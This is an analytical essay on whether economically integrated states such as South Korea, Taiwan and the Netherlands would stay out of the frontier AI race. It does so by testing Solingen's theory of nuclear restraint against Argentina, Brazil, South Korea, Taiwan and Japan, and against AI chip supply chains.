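# Whether economically integrated states would forgo racing for frontier AI

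## The states, the race and three kinds of restraint

An economically integrated state is one whose growth depends heavily on foreign trade, capital and technology. South Korea and Taiwan are two examples, and both once worked on nuclear weapons programmes but stopped. Etel Solingen (1994) argued in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* that ties to the world economy help to explain such choices, because leaders who stay in power through trade and foreign investment have little reason to pursue a bomb programme that puts both at risk. The question is whether the same reasoning would lead economically integrated states to stay out of the race to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, or even to help slow that race.

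People look to nuclear history for an answer because so few technologies that powerful have failed to spread. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-making group Longview Philanthropy, points out in the magazine Asterisk that virtually every other invention of the 1940s is now everywhere, while only nine countries have the bomb. Forecasters expected far more, and in March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. Robichaud argues, while admitting that he is simplifying, that the great majority of governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb.

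The comparison has many critics. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. A common objection is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Hatz thinks the comparison is still worthwhile, because finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That seems right for this question, because Solingen's explanation depends on economic growth, and the bomb and AI seem to differ most in how they affect growth.

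The main legal agreement limiting nuclear weapons is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, a bargain between two groups of states. Those that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to pass the technology on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, without a deadline. The others promised not to acquire the weapons and accepted safeguards run by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they could expect technical help with civilian nuclear power. The early treaty was weak, and Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa stayed out. After India's test explosion of 1974, the countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed on common guidelines for sensitive sales, and evasion became slower and more expensive. The treaty now has 191 signatories.

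### What a frontier model takes

Developers train a model by running huge amounts of arithmetic over text and other data. They measure this training compute in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²³ operations, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Frontier models use far more compute. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles the underlying data, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, some 200 times the threshold. It estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), some 5,000 times the threshold, but labels that figure speculative.

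Arithmetic on this scale takes specialized chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands, and no country makes the leading ones alone. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the main stages and the firms at each:

| Stage | Firms | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | United States; China |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
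| Fabrication | TSMC, for nearly all leading-edge AI chips | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

ASML's machines etch the finest patterns onto silicon. TSMC uses them to make the chip, then joins it to stacks of memory that the three memory firms ship to it. The last three rows are chokepoints, stages where suppliers are so few that they can shut a buyer out, and each depends on a small or medium-sized trading economy. Other integrated states supply money. Gulf investment in AI is large enough that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists its disruption among the possible effects of the war in Iran.

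### Which states, and how far back they are

A second-tier state could attempt the technology but is not one of the leading powers, which for AI are the United States and China. This report focuses on second-tier states that depend on trade, such as South Korea, Japan, Taiwan (treated here as a state, whatever its diplomatic position), the Netherlands, Germany, Singapore, the UAE and Canada.

The United States and China also trade heavily, so closed economies don't set them apart. Solingen confined her claim to undecided second-tier states, which she called "fence-sitters". In her view, security competition explained the decisions of the first five nuclear powers almost by itself, while the fence-sitters chose later, in a far more integrated world economy. AI has a similar divide, and the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip describes it as two races. Washington and Beijing are in a real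 contest to be first, while other countries are choosing between ways to manage their dependence.

Second-tier states are far behind in hardware. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. Germany, Japan and France once led in high-performance computing, but by May 2025 they had only marginal shares of the world's AI clusters, according to a separate Epoch AI count. Training compute is even more concentrated. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Dror Poleg adds up the estimated compute behind frontier models and finds nearly all of it in the two leading countries as of August 2026.

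Model output is also lopsided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. The French and British models were Europe's only two, so Germany and the Netherlands had none.

The gap in ability is narrower. Every model that topped Epoch AI's Capabilities Index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. (Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind under both the United States and Britain, but its owner is American.) In May 2025 the French firm Mistral released a model that scored about 135, when OpenAI's o3 was near 147. That put Mistral about seven months behind Anthropic, which had released a model that scored 134 the previous October. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese firm Moonshot, is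 a more striking case. It scored 145 in November 2025 on roughly a hundredth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which had scored 147 four months earlier.

These estimates are rough, and the frontier has moved since. Still, they suggest that a rich second-tier state could get near the frontier if it spent enough, which would make staying out a choice.

Racing means spending to reach or keep the frontier chiefly because others might get there first, so a state can get near the frontier without racing. A government that pays for a model in its own language so that its hospitals can use it is not racing, however much it spends. A state also does not need every row of the table above to race, since it could buy its chips abroad. This holds even if oiip is right that no country outside the leading pair can realistically secure all the layers, whatever it spends. The London think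 tank Chatham House advises middle powers to specialize, align, share or hedge instead of copying the superpowers.

### Abstention, supply restraint and a general limit

"Holding back" could mean any of three things, and they cost different states very different amounts.

**Abstention** is a state's decision not to train frontier models of its own. South Korea made the equivalent nuclear decision when it dropped its weapons effort and met its NPT obligations. The Dutch government would be abstaining in AI if it could afford a frontier laboratory but chose to rent American models instead. The Netherlands' lack of an entry in the 2025 count is evidence of restraint only if Dutch officials considered training frontier models and decided against it.

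A state practises **supply restraint** when it withholds or limits the chips, tools, sites or capital that others need to race. The United States and several of its allies already control exports of chipmaking equipment, including EUV machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, so controlling their export depends on the Dutch government. "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, would build such controls into a system in which member states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly restrict essential inputs to states that stay outside.

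Smuggling also weakens supply restraint. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Some of the chips may have gone through Malaysia, another trading state. Epoch AI notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

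**A general limit** is a binding ceiling on frontier AI development that applies to all parties, including the leading powers. An example would be a treaty that banned any training run above a set amount of compute, whether in California or Seoul. Several governments already attach legal duties, such as reporting or testing, to models above a compute threshold. Lawmakers could use the same measure to set a ceiling, but the existing duties don't cap development. The NPT was not a general limit, because it let the states that already had the bomb keep it. The closest nuclear precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body a monopoly over all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one interpretation in Hatz's review is that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

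A state can accept one kind of restraint and refuse another. For a chip exporter that trains no frontier model, which is roughly Taiwan's position, abstention costs very little because the exporter keeps selling to everyone who does train. Turning away a single customer need not cost much either while demand exceeds supply, because another buyer will take the chips. In December 2025, a Micron executive described the gap between demand and supply as the widest in his 25 years in the industry.

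A general limit, by contrast, reduces demand from all buyers. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins the memory to the chip) in 2025, by value. The Korean and Taiwanese firms in those businesses therefore depend on four American customers, and those customers depend on the AI build-out.

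How much they would lose is harder to say. Chips also run finished models, so a ceiling on training would leave some of the demand for chips intact. The credit insurer Allianz Trade, cited in *US AI imports surge, report finds* (Cueto, 2026), estimates that exports of "AI-enabling goods" were worth $3.8 trillion in 2025, or 15% of global trade, and came mostly from Asia. That figure is an upper bound, because the category covers semiconductors and digital equipment in general, and only some of those exports depend on the race. Losing even a modest fraction of them would seriously hurt an economy built on chip exports.

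France is closer to the opposite case. It has a developer, Mistral, but none of the firms in the table. If France abstained alone, it would give up its own contender while everyone else carried on. A general limit would bind its rivals too and cost it few chip sales. France could easily promise supply restraint, since it has little in this supply chain to withhold.

### The argument from nuclear history

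Set out in steps, the case for expecting restraint is this:

1. Integration into the world economy made second-tier states give up the bomb.
2. It did so because the bomb brought no growth and put growth at risk.
3. Trading partners punished the pursuit of the bomb.
4. Frontier AI is like the bomb in these respects.
5. So integrated states would hold back from frontier AI.

The first three premises come from Solingen but are blunter than her claims. She wrote about ruling coalitions rather than whole countries, said only that those pursuing economic liberalization seemed "more likely" to join regional nuclear agreements, and did not dismiss security. On punishment, she wrote that since the 1970s, states that kept their nuclear intentions ambiguous had directly or indirectly lost some access to foreign markets, capital and technology.

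But she thought leaders who wanted open markets saw little benefit in large nuclear programmes even apart from the penalties, because the programmes also enlarged the state and fed inflation. Premises 2 and 3 can therefore fail separately when applied to AI. Even if trading partners don't punish AI programmes, a government might stay out because a programme would strain its budget. If AI brings growth, partners would have to punish hard enough to outweigh the gain.

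The whole case for expecting integrated states to forgo the AI race depends on premise 4, which Solingen never wrote. If that premise is false, the nuclear record is no longer a reason to expect restraint. A government might still stay out of the race because of the price, or because it expects to rent what it needs.

The words "hold back" in the conclusion are also a problem because they cover three kinds of restraint, and the nuclear record doesn't support them equally. It is mainly evidence for abstention, since the fence-sitters gave up weapons of their own. The exporters' guidelines after 1974 are some precedent for supply restraint. There is almost no precedent for a general limit. When the Cold War ended, after two decades of the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union were still targeting each other with some 57,000 nuclear weapons.

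## Why coalitions that wanted open markets gave up nuclear weapons

Solingen's theory explains a government's nuclear policy by which interests kept it in power and how those interests made their money. South Korea, Taiwan and Israel each faced roughly constant dangers for over thirty years, yet some of them changed their nuclear policies, so the level of threat can't explain the changes. Democracy doesn't explain them either. Elected governments in India and Pakistan failed to agree on giving up the bomb, while military dictatorships in Argentina and Brazil began to cooperate on nuclear matters in 1980.

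In 1994 she asked why some governments ended their nuclear ambiguity with a commitment that they then honoured, a narrower question than who builds a bomb. Nuclear ambiguity was her term for the way many fence-sitters kept other countries guessing about their intentions, either by refusing full international inspection or by cheating on the inspections they had accepted. A signature alone didn't count as a commitment, since Iraq had ratified the NPT and pursued a weapon anyway. The fullest commitment she considered was a nuclear-weapon-free zone, an agreement that bans the weapons from a whole region.

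### The two coalitions

An internationalizing coalition is a ruling alliance that seeks power through growth in the world economy. Its core members are exporters, large banks and industrial groups that can survive without state protection, people with money they can move abroad, and the central bank and other monetary agencies. Smaller firms that supply the exporters often join, along with their skilled workers, and so do managers, scientists and other professionals whose work depends on an open world economy. Solingen's 1994 article calls these coalitions "liberalizing" rather than "liberal" because they opened their economies selectively and the state often steered the process. They didn't have to be democratic, and generals ran several of them.

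An inward-looking coalition relies on protected industry, state enterprise, self-sufficiency and nationalism. Its members include firms that compete with imports, state employees, unskilled workers, many small businesses, and politicians who win support by handing out jobs in state companies. Armed forces that buy their weapons abroad may belong too, because economic reform usually cuts their budgets. Nationalist and religious movements supply much of its popular appeal.

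India's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), then in opposition, came close to the second type in the early 1990s. It wanted to ban foreign loans, investment and imports, and to build and deploy nuclear weapons. Carmakers, food processors and banks that feared foreign competition increasingly supported the party. These Indian banks were on the opposite side from the large banks in the general description, which suggests that the side a firm takes depends less on its sector than on whether it expects to win or lose from foreign competition.

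Both coalitions are ideal types, and most governments mix the two. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Solingen put more weight on the leaders themselves. Leaders who depend on trade risk their political standing and reputation, as well as growth, if they pursue a weapons programme. Leaders who rule through self-sufficiency and nationalism risk less and can use the programme to win support at home. She used this difference to explain why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan renounced nuclear weapons while several Middle Eastern governments pursued them.

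### What ambiguity cost abroad

The external penalties came first. In 1976 the United States adopted the Symington amendment, which cut off American aid to countries that traded in uranium-enrichment technology without full international safeguards. A non-proliferation law of the late 1970s made such safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports. After India's nuclear test, exporting countries agreed on common guidelines and formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a buyer refused by the United States could no longer count on finding another seller.

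These rules gave people outside the nuclear sector a reason to care about nuclear policy. Solingen's example is a company that wants to import advanced computers. It starts to care whether its government accepts inspectors only when a refusal prevents it from getting them. A government that depends on such companies therefore has a reason to consider in advance how its nuclear policy will affect them.

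Lenders sometimes applied pressure as well. *The New Multilateralism and Nonproliferation* (Solingen, 1995) reports that in the 1980s the World Bank threatened to withdraw funding from Eletrobrás, Brazil's state electricity company, because the company had taken over the country's nuclear power plants. Japan held back loans and investment from Pakistan in 1992 over its nuclear programme. The United States had already cut off aid to Pakistan, and in July 1991 Pakistan said it might sign the NPT without waiting for India if the aid resumed.

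The commitments also brought rewards. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa soon came off the lists that restricted sales of "dual use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Solingen's 1994 article also mentions debt relief, export markets, food imports and investment as benefits that a government could distribute to its supporters.

This pressure is easy to exaggerate. Solingen described the links between nuclear policy and access to foreign capital and technology as "mild but creeping". China escaped them because it built its bomb before they mattered to its economic plans. Solingen also conceded that businesses may not have consciously considered nuclear policy when planning their political moves. If they didn't, they can't have lobbied over it, which weakens the story about the computer importer. The theory can still hold if leaders considered nuclear policy on behalf of businesses,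 but then it depends on what a few ministers were thinking, which is harder to document than a lobbying campaign.

### What the programmes cost at home

The domestic costs had more to do with who controlled the state. Large nuclear programmes were expensive. Solingen cites an estimate that an Indian weapons programme would have taken three-quarters of the outlay in the country's proposed Fourth Five-Year Plan. Spending on that scale feeds deficits and inflation, which finance ministries and central banks were trying to bring down.

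For internationalizers, another problem was that the money went to the groups most likely to resist economic reform, namely state bureaucracies and industrial firms that depended on government contracts. Some programmes had budgets that nobody outside them could check. In the late 1960s Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, reportedly tried to rein in the country's nuclear programme, which had drawn on unsupervised funds since his predecessor David Ben-Gurion was in office. Weakening the programme benefited Eshkol's faction politically, apart from its effect on relations with Washington.

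International inspection could help reformers. A government that ends its nuclear ambiguity has to open its budgets further, and an overstaffed nuclear agency is harder to defend once outsiders can see what it spends. A finance minister might therefore welcome inspectors mainly for budgetary reasons.

### Whether restraint was a sacrifice

Leaders of a coalition that gave up its nuclear option under these conditions may have wanted a bomb but decided that access to foreign markets was worth more, or they may never have thought the programme was worth much. Solingen thinks the first explanation is incomplete, because internationalizing coalitions saw "little inherent benefit in a policy of nuclear ambiguity".

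She uses no algebra, but a simple inequality shows why this matters. A coalition will stay out when

S + G < D + P

where S is the security and prestige it expects from the programme, G is the growth the programme would add, D is the domestic cost to the coalition, and P is the cost of foreign penalties. G should include only growth that the state couldn't get without the programme.

G was zero or negative for the bomb. The economically useful part of nuclear technology was electricity, and a state could get that more easily without a weapons option. South Korea needed Western-supplied reactors to reduce its dependence on oil, and a weapons programme would have put them at risk. D was positive, for the reasons above. So a coalition that placed a modest value on S would stay out even if P was small, and one that placed almost no value on S would stay out without any penalties. This fits fairly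 well with Solingen's description of the penalties as mild. If restraint had been purely a bargain, mild penalties would have had to persuade governments to give up something they badly wanted.

With frontier AI, the terms of the inequality could change sign. G is positive if having its own frontier model helps a country's economy grow. D might become negative, because the exporters, banks and skilled professionals who gained from nuclear restraint are among the people most likely to build AI systems or sell services based on them. An internationalizing coalition would have no domestic reason to suppress a programme that strengthened its own members, and penalties as mild as those of the nuclear era would then be unlikely to stop the programme.

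D could also stay positive. If a government heavily subsidised a national AI company with no prospect of exports, its finance ministry would have many of the same complaints that the old nuclear programmes provoked. We can't use the nuclear theory to predict which kind of programme a country will get.

The argument relies heavily on the claim of "little inherent benefit", but the evidence for it is limited. Solingen points out that leaders can only present nuclear decisions as matters of national security, whatever their real motives, so records of domestic motives are scarce. An indirect test is whether some internationalizers tried to cut these programmes before foreign penalties existed, as we would expect if they disliked the programmes for their own reasons.

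### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil are useful for this because neither relied on a superpower's guarantee when it gave up its nuclear option, and because both switched between the two kinds of coalition several times. Solingen's account runs roughly as follows:

| Period | Government | Economic policy | Nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1950s | Perón (Argentina); Vargas (Brazil) | Protected industry, suspicion of foreign capital | Independent national programmes |
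| 1954–55 | Café Filho (Brazil) | Efforts to attract foreign investment | Dismissal of the programme's leading advocate |
| 1956 to early 1960s | Kubitschek, Quadros, Goulart (Brazil) | Protected industry, resistance to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Renewed push for independence |
| Late 1970s | Videla (Argentina) | Market reforms | Failed attempt to cut the programme; first steps towards cooperation with Brazil |
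| Mid-1980s | Alfonsín (Argentina); Sarney (Brazil) | Mixed, with no decisive opening | Slow cooperation; a parallel military programme in Brazil |
| Around 1990 | Menem (Argentina); Collor (Brazil) | Rapid opening and privatization | Joint renunciation and mutual inspection |
| From 1992 | Franco (Brazil) | Attacks on foreign lenders | Talk of nuclear sovereignty, but continued progress on inspection |

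The second row is the most useful for judging motive because its events took place more than twenty years before the Symington amendment. In 1954 Admiral Álvaro Alberto, who directed Brazil's National Research Council, tried to buy three uranium-enrichment ultracentrifuges from West Germany. Café Filho, who became interim president that year and set out to attract foreign investment, dismissed Alberto and gave the United States a two-year monopoly on researching and extracting Brazil's uranium.

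In a similar episode in Argentina, President Arturo Frondizi accepted an IMF stabilization plan and let foreign companies exploit the country's oil reserves. Solingen connects this period of opening with attempts in the 1960s to shrink the nuclear programme and reduce its autonomy.

These episodes suggest that internationalizers had their own reasons to dislike nuclear programmes, but they don't prove it, because Washington could apply pressure without a law. Critics in Brazil accused the United States of "improper" influence over Café Filho, and his successor set up a parliamentary inquiry, which recommended an independent nuclear programme. Both episodes also predate the period *Nuclear Logics* covers.

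Reformers in Argentina's military government of the late 1970s wanted to cut the nuclear programme but couldn't. The economy minister, José Martínez de Hoz, attacked it as one more costly branch of an overgrown state. But the navy had protected the programme since the armed services divided up the state's industrial assets after the coup of 1955, and it kept the programme going throughout the 1970s and 1980s, even after Martínez de Hoz lost his post.

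Solingen's explanation is that weak internationalizing coalitions need partners and can't risk appearing to take orders from foreigners. This is plausible and fits Argentina, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a reforming government keeps its nuclear programme, we can always say its coalition was too weak, unless we can measure the coalition's strength independently of what happened to the programme.

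The breakthrough came when strong reformers governed Argentina and Brazil at the same time. In Argentina, Carlos Menem belonged to Perón's party, but he privatized public services, balanced the budget and attracted a great deal of foreign investment. The navy had controlled the nuclear programme for more than 35 years, and Menem put it under a planning director whose main aim was to privatize it. In Brazil, Fernando Collor shut down suspected nuclear weapons test sites. The two governments explicitly renounced nuclear weapons in November 1990 and approved arrangements for inspecting each other's facilities in December 1991. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

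The events after Collor resigned over a corruption scandal in 1992 are perhaps better evidence. His successor, Itamar Franco, courted nationalists and the military, attacked the international lenders and endorsed statements about Brazil's sovereignty in nuclear matters. The lower house of Congress still approved the inspection agreements in late 1993, under heavy pressure from the foreign and economic ministries. Economic officials pressing legislators to accept nuclear inspectors is very close to what we would expect under the theory.

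Another explanation for part of this history is that the money ran out. Both countries had committed billions of dollars to nuclear projects in the 1970s and had severe debt problems in the 1980s. Solingen treats the cuts to these projects as part of a reform programme that strengthened market-oriented groups, but a nearly bankrupt government might have had to make them whoever was in charge. Debt can explain why the nuclear programmes shrank, but not why the two countries let each other's inspectors in.

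A more basic dispute is whether these countries wanted a bomb at all. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that Argentina's governments, including the military ones, never decided to build one. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, called the idea of a Brazilian bomb "stupid" because "We have no threats" (quoted in Debs and Monteiro, *Nuclear Politics*, 2016). One minister's opinion doesn't settle the matter, especially since parts of the Brazilian military ran a programme with weapons applications.

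Solingen's theory doesn't depend on either country having wanted a bomb. She says the military governments refrained from developing nuclear weapons and from threatening to, and she explains why their successors gave up ambiguity. But the dispute over whether the two countries wanted a bomb matters a good deal if these cases are to serve as a precedent for AI. If S was close to zero, Argentina and Brazil gave up very little, and their history shows only that coalitions will drop expensive projects they don't value. A country that believed frontier AI was vital to its security or growth would be in a different position. South Korea and Taiwan, which had dangerous neighbours, are harder tests.

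### Where the theory applies and how it could fail

Besides being restricted to second-tier states, the theory also assumes what Solingen calls a particular "world-time", in which the global economy is highly integrated and international institutions are already in place. *Nuclear Logics* covers the period after governments concluded the NPT in 1968. In *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Solingen explains that this lets her compare countries that all faced the same international rules. Those rules alone can't explain differences in how the countries behaved.

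This is a sensible way to study nuclear decisions, but it leaves the theory with little basis for predicting what integrated states would do without such rules. When suppliers and lenders penalized nuclear ambiguity, they could point to a standard that most countries had accepted, and a government that gave way could say it was joining the rest of the world. No comparable treaty covers frontier AI, so a government that stayed out today would have no such standard to join.

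Integration also doesn't guarantee cooperation on security. Solingen's 1994 article gives China as an example of a country whose ruling coalition wanted foreign trade but resisted international rules on other subjects. She thought tolerance for this selectiveness might be "rapidly declining". A year later she was less sure, and wrote that it was "not yet clear" whether such coalitions could continue to keep trade separate from other subjects. The theory's external costs exist only if trading partners are prepared to link trade to those other subjects.

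Solingen's 1994 article describes "a pattern, not an infallible rule", and she wrote in her reply to reviewers that probabilistic statements "are as good as it gets in the social sciences". A single exception therefore wouldn't refute her argument. She did make one claim that was easier to check. She wrote in 1994 that, of the states beyond the original five that had considered a nuclear option in the previous three decades, none had endorsed a nuclear-weapon-free zone under a nationalist coalition.

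Her reply also lists three developments that could lead internationalizing states to acquire nuclear weapons. Their leaders might miscalculate and appeal too strongly to nationalism, inward-looking and protectionist coalitions might replace them, or a global recession might drive them from power. She had raised these possibilities in 2006, when the world economy was doing well, and noted that they had become more relevant by 2008.

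Of the three, a leader who still depended on foreign markets and built a bomb anyway would do the most damage to her theory. If a protectionist coalition took power and built one, the forecast of restraint would be wrong but the theory would be right, because it predicts that such coalitions will find the bomb attractive. A recession would remove the condition on which restraint depends, since leaders can't stay in power by delivering growth through trade if trade no longer produces it.

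The second possibility is realistic for the countries in this report. Solingen developed her theory for industrializing states, but a later chapter, *Domestic coalitions*, applies the same two types of coalition to rich democracies and uses them to help explain Brexit and Donald Trump's election. An economically integrated state that agreed to hold back from frontier AI could abandon that commitment after one election, long before its trade figures changed.

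## How well the nuclear record supports the theory

South Korea and Taiwan both had dangerous neighbours and started work towards a bomb, so they probably gave up something they wanted, which is hard to say of Argentina or Brazil. If they stopped because of their ties to the world economy, the first premise of the argument is well supported. But both relied on the United States for protection, as Japan did, and many scholars think this explains their restraint and that trade had little to do with it.

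### The case for American protection and pressure

Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that a state builds nuclear weapons only if it faces a serious threat that it can't trust an ally to deal with, and is strong enough, or well enough protected, to deter an enemy from attacking before the weapons are ready. A weak state therefore won't get the chance to finish a bomb without an ally's protection, and if that ally is reliable, it doesn't need the bomb. They rate each state by the threat it faced, its power relative to its adversaries and the protection it had from allies.

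Protection may not be enough by itself, since a threatened ally can doubt whether its protector would really fight. Gene Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) that Washington got West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons by combining promises of protection with threats to withdraw it. West Germany is a difficult case for Solingen's theory because it was already a major exporter when its leaders became interested in nuclear weapons in the late 1950s. *Nuclear Logics* starts in 1968, which may be sensible for other reasons but leaves this case out.

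Nicholas Miller comes closer to Solingen's position in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He argues that once American law made sanctions a credible threat in the late 1970s, governments considered them before starting a weapons programme. Those that depended heavily on the United States for trade or defence mostly didn't start. The governments that went ahead were inward-looking and had little to lose, and sanctions failed to stop them.

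Miller and Solingen would therefore expect nearly the same countries to abstain, but for different reasons. In the earlier inequality, Solingen puts a lot of weight on D, the domestic cost, while Miller explains restraint by P, the foreign penalties. Monteiro and Debs explain restraint mainly by S, the expected security benefit, which is low for a state with a good ally.

### South Korea

South Korea's leader, General Park Chung-hee, started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s. The Nixon administration had told its Asian allies to do more for their own defence and had withdrawn one of the two American divisions there. Park's government arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel.

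India's test in 1974 led American officials to watch such sales more closely. They pressed Paris and Seoul to cancel their deal, and warned the South Koreans that the wider security relationship and loans for power reactors were at stake. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and dropped the French plant early in 1976. Some weapons-related work continued, and it became more urgent in 1977 when President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining American ground troops. The programme ended only after Park's assassination in 1979, under Chun Doo-hwan, who needed American support for his new regime.

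This history fits the protection and coercion account well. Interest in the bomb rose when American protection looked weaker and fell when Washington made threats, but Park's economic strategy hardly changed. He had turned the economy towards exports in 1964, so his coalition had been internationalizing for years when he began the weapons programme.

Solingen accepts that the United States coerced South Korea more strongly than it did Japan, but argues that Park's economic strategy explains why he had so much to lose. Unlike North Korea's leaders, who chose *juche*, or self-reliance, Park chose an alliance that gave him military protection and access to foreign markets, capital and technology. He wanted political stability through growth, and a bomb would have endangered both. American threats worked because his rule depended on benefits that the United States could withdraw.

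That is a good explanation of why Park backed down, but not of why he started. If growth and nuclear restraint were as closely tied as Solingen suggests, either the programme was a blunder from the beginning or Park thought he could hide it. A simpler interpretation is that he valued the bomb enough to risk some growth for it until the United States increased that risk.

Later events also suggest that integration wasn't enough to settle whether South Korea would seek nuclear weapons. As North Korea acquired missiles that could reach the United States, South Korean leaders began to talk about nuclear weapons again. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear questions and to send strategic forces to the peninsula more visibly, and Seoul reaffirmed its non-proliferation commitments. *The End of Inhibition* (Anderson, Bell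 and Tretter, 2023) describes this as the United States having to "pay more" for South Korean restraint. South Korea traded far more in 2023 than in 1975. If trade were the main reason for its restraint, we would expect the United States to have had to offer less than before.

The South Korean case still gives Solingen's theory some support, because Seoul settled for consultation with the United States and some visible US deployments. We would expect a government that was close to building a bomb to demand more.

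### Taiwan

China's first nuclear test, in 1964, alarmed Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang. The party set up a research programme that could lead to weapons, and a Canadian-supplied reactor suitable for making plutonium started up in 1973. Taiwan had by then ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1976, after signs of secret reprocessing work, the United States demanded that Taiwan stop, and the government promised not to reprocess fuel. The United States made further demands in 1977.

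Taiwan resumed sensitive nuclear work in the 1980s, after the United States had broken off diplomatic relations with it in 1979 and ended their defence treaty a year later. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at the nuclear research institute who had been informing for the CIA, left for the United States. American officials then insisted that Taiwan shut the reactor, and it did.

Solingen asks why American pressure worked on Taiwan when it failed elsewhere. She quotes Joseph Yager, a specialist on Taiwan's nuclear policy, who wondered why the Taiwanese authorities had yielded "so readily". She argues that the KMT stayed in power by delivering growth. It needed foreign investment and export markets, and it wanted large foreign reserves to offset its diplomatic isolation. Nuclear weapons would have put all of these at risk. She also found evidence of opposition to nuclear weapons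 within Taiwan.

But Yager was writing in 1985, before Chang's departure revealed how much work had continued. Each time the Americans caught Taiwan, it gave way readily and then resumed the work. We would expect roughly this pattern if foreign pressure was decisive and dependence on trade made it easy to give in. The pattern is harder to explain if the ruling coalition disliked the programme for its own reasons. Yager thought Taiwan wanted the option of building weapons rather than the weapons themselves, and keeping that option open may have seemed a modest risk even to leaders who cared a great deal about exports.

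Military dependence could also explain why Taiwan gave in, since an island facing invasion can't easily defy its only protector. But the security scholars' own classification gives Solingen's theory some support. A chapter of Debs and Monteiro's *Nuclear Politics* covers eight "loose allies", states whose ties to a protector were weaker than those of Japan or South Korea: Sweden, China, Israel, India, South Africa, North Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan. Six of them built nuclear weapons. The other two, Sweden and Taiwan, had governments committed to exporting.

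Eight countries is a small sample, and Sweden decided before most of the others. Israel and South Africa also traded heavily, so trade volume doesn't separate the two groups. If anything separates them, it is the outlook of the ruling coalition, as Solingen claims. Still, the pattern suggests that weak alliances usually failed to prevent a bomb and that something else influenced Taiwan's decision.

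### Japan

After 1945 Japan left most of its defence to the United States and concentrated on economic growth, a policy later called the Yoshida Doctrine after Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida. In 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō announced that Japan would not make nuclear weapons, possess them or allow them into the country. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976.

Solingen calls Japan's non-nuclear status "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and fewer might have been enough. She lists the American alliance, the growth strategy of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, institutional constraints, and the public's "nuclear allergy" in the only country to have suffered nuclear attack. Together these made a non-nuclear Japan virtually inevitable. She thinks the Yoshida Doctrine linked the other causes, but she doesn't claim that it acted alone.

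The admission weakens her case more than it may seem to. Japan is the largest economy among her successful cases, but public opinion and the alliance might have produced the same result even under a different growth strategy. Japan therefore adds little to the evidence that integration causes restraint.

Japan is better evidence against the coercion argument. Its most important nuclear decisions came in the 1970s, when its alliance with the United States was at its lowest point and Japanese leaders doubted American commitments. Solingen writes that Nixon and other officials signalled that they would tolerate a Japanese bomb, and perhaps encouraged one. If American opposition had been the main obstacle, Japan should have moved towards a weapon then. No strong demand for a bomb developed in Japan, so Washington never had to deny it one.

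Something similar happened after North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, when Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, a conservative, had to shut down a debate about Japanese nuclear weapons as criticism grew in his own party, its coalition partner, the opposition and abroad. Criticism from so many sides suggests that the taboo no longer depended on exporters, if it ever had.

### Why these cases can't settle the dispute

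All three countries had working alliances and strong internationalizing coalitions. Solingen concedes that this makes them easy cases for the alliance explanation, so its success there proves little. The same objection applies to her own theory, since we would expect it to do well in the same three places. To separate the two explanations we need countries that had one condition but not the other:

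| | Internationalizing coalition | Inward-looking coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Superpower commitment | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan: stopped or abstained | North Korea, Pakistan, Iraq: pursued weapons |
| No superpower guarantee | Argentina and Brazil around 1990: renounced the option | Libya before its turn towards the West: pursued weapons |

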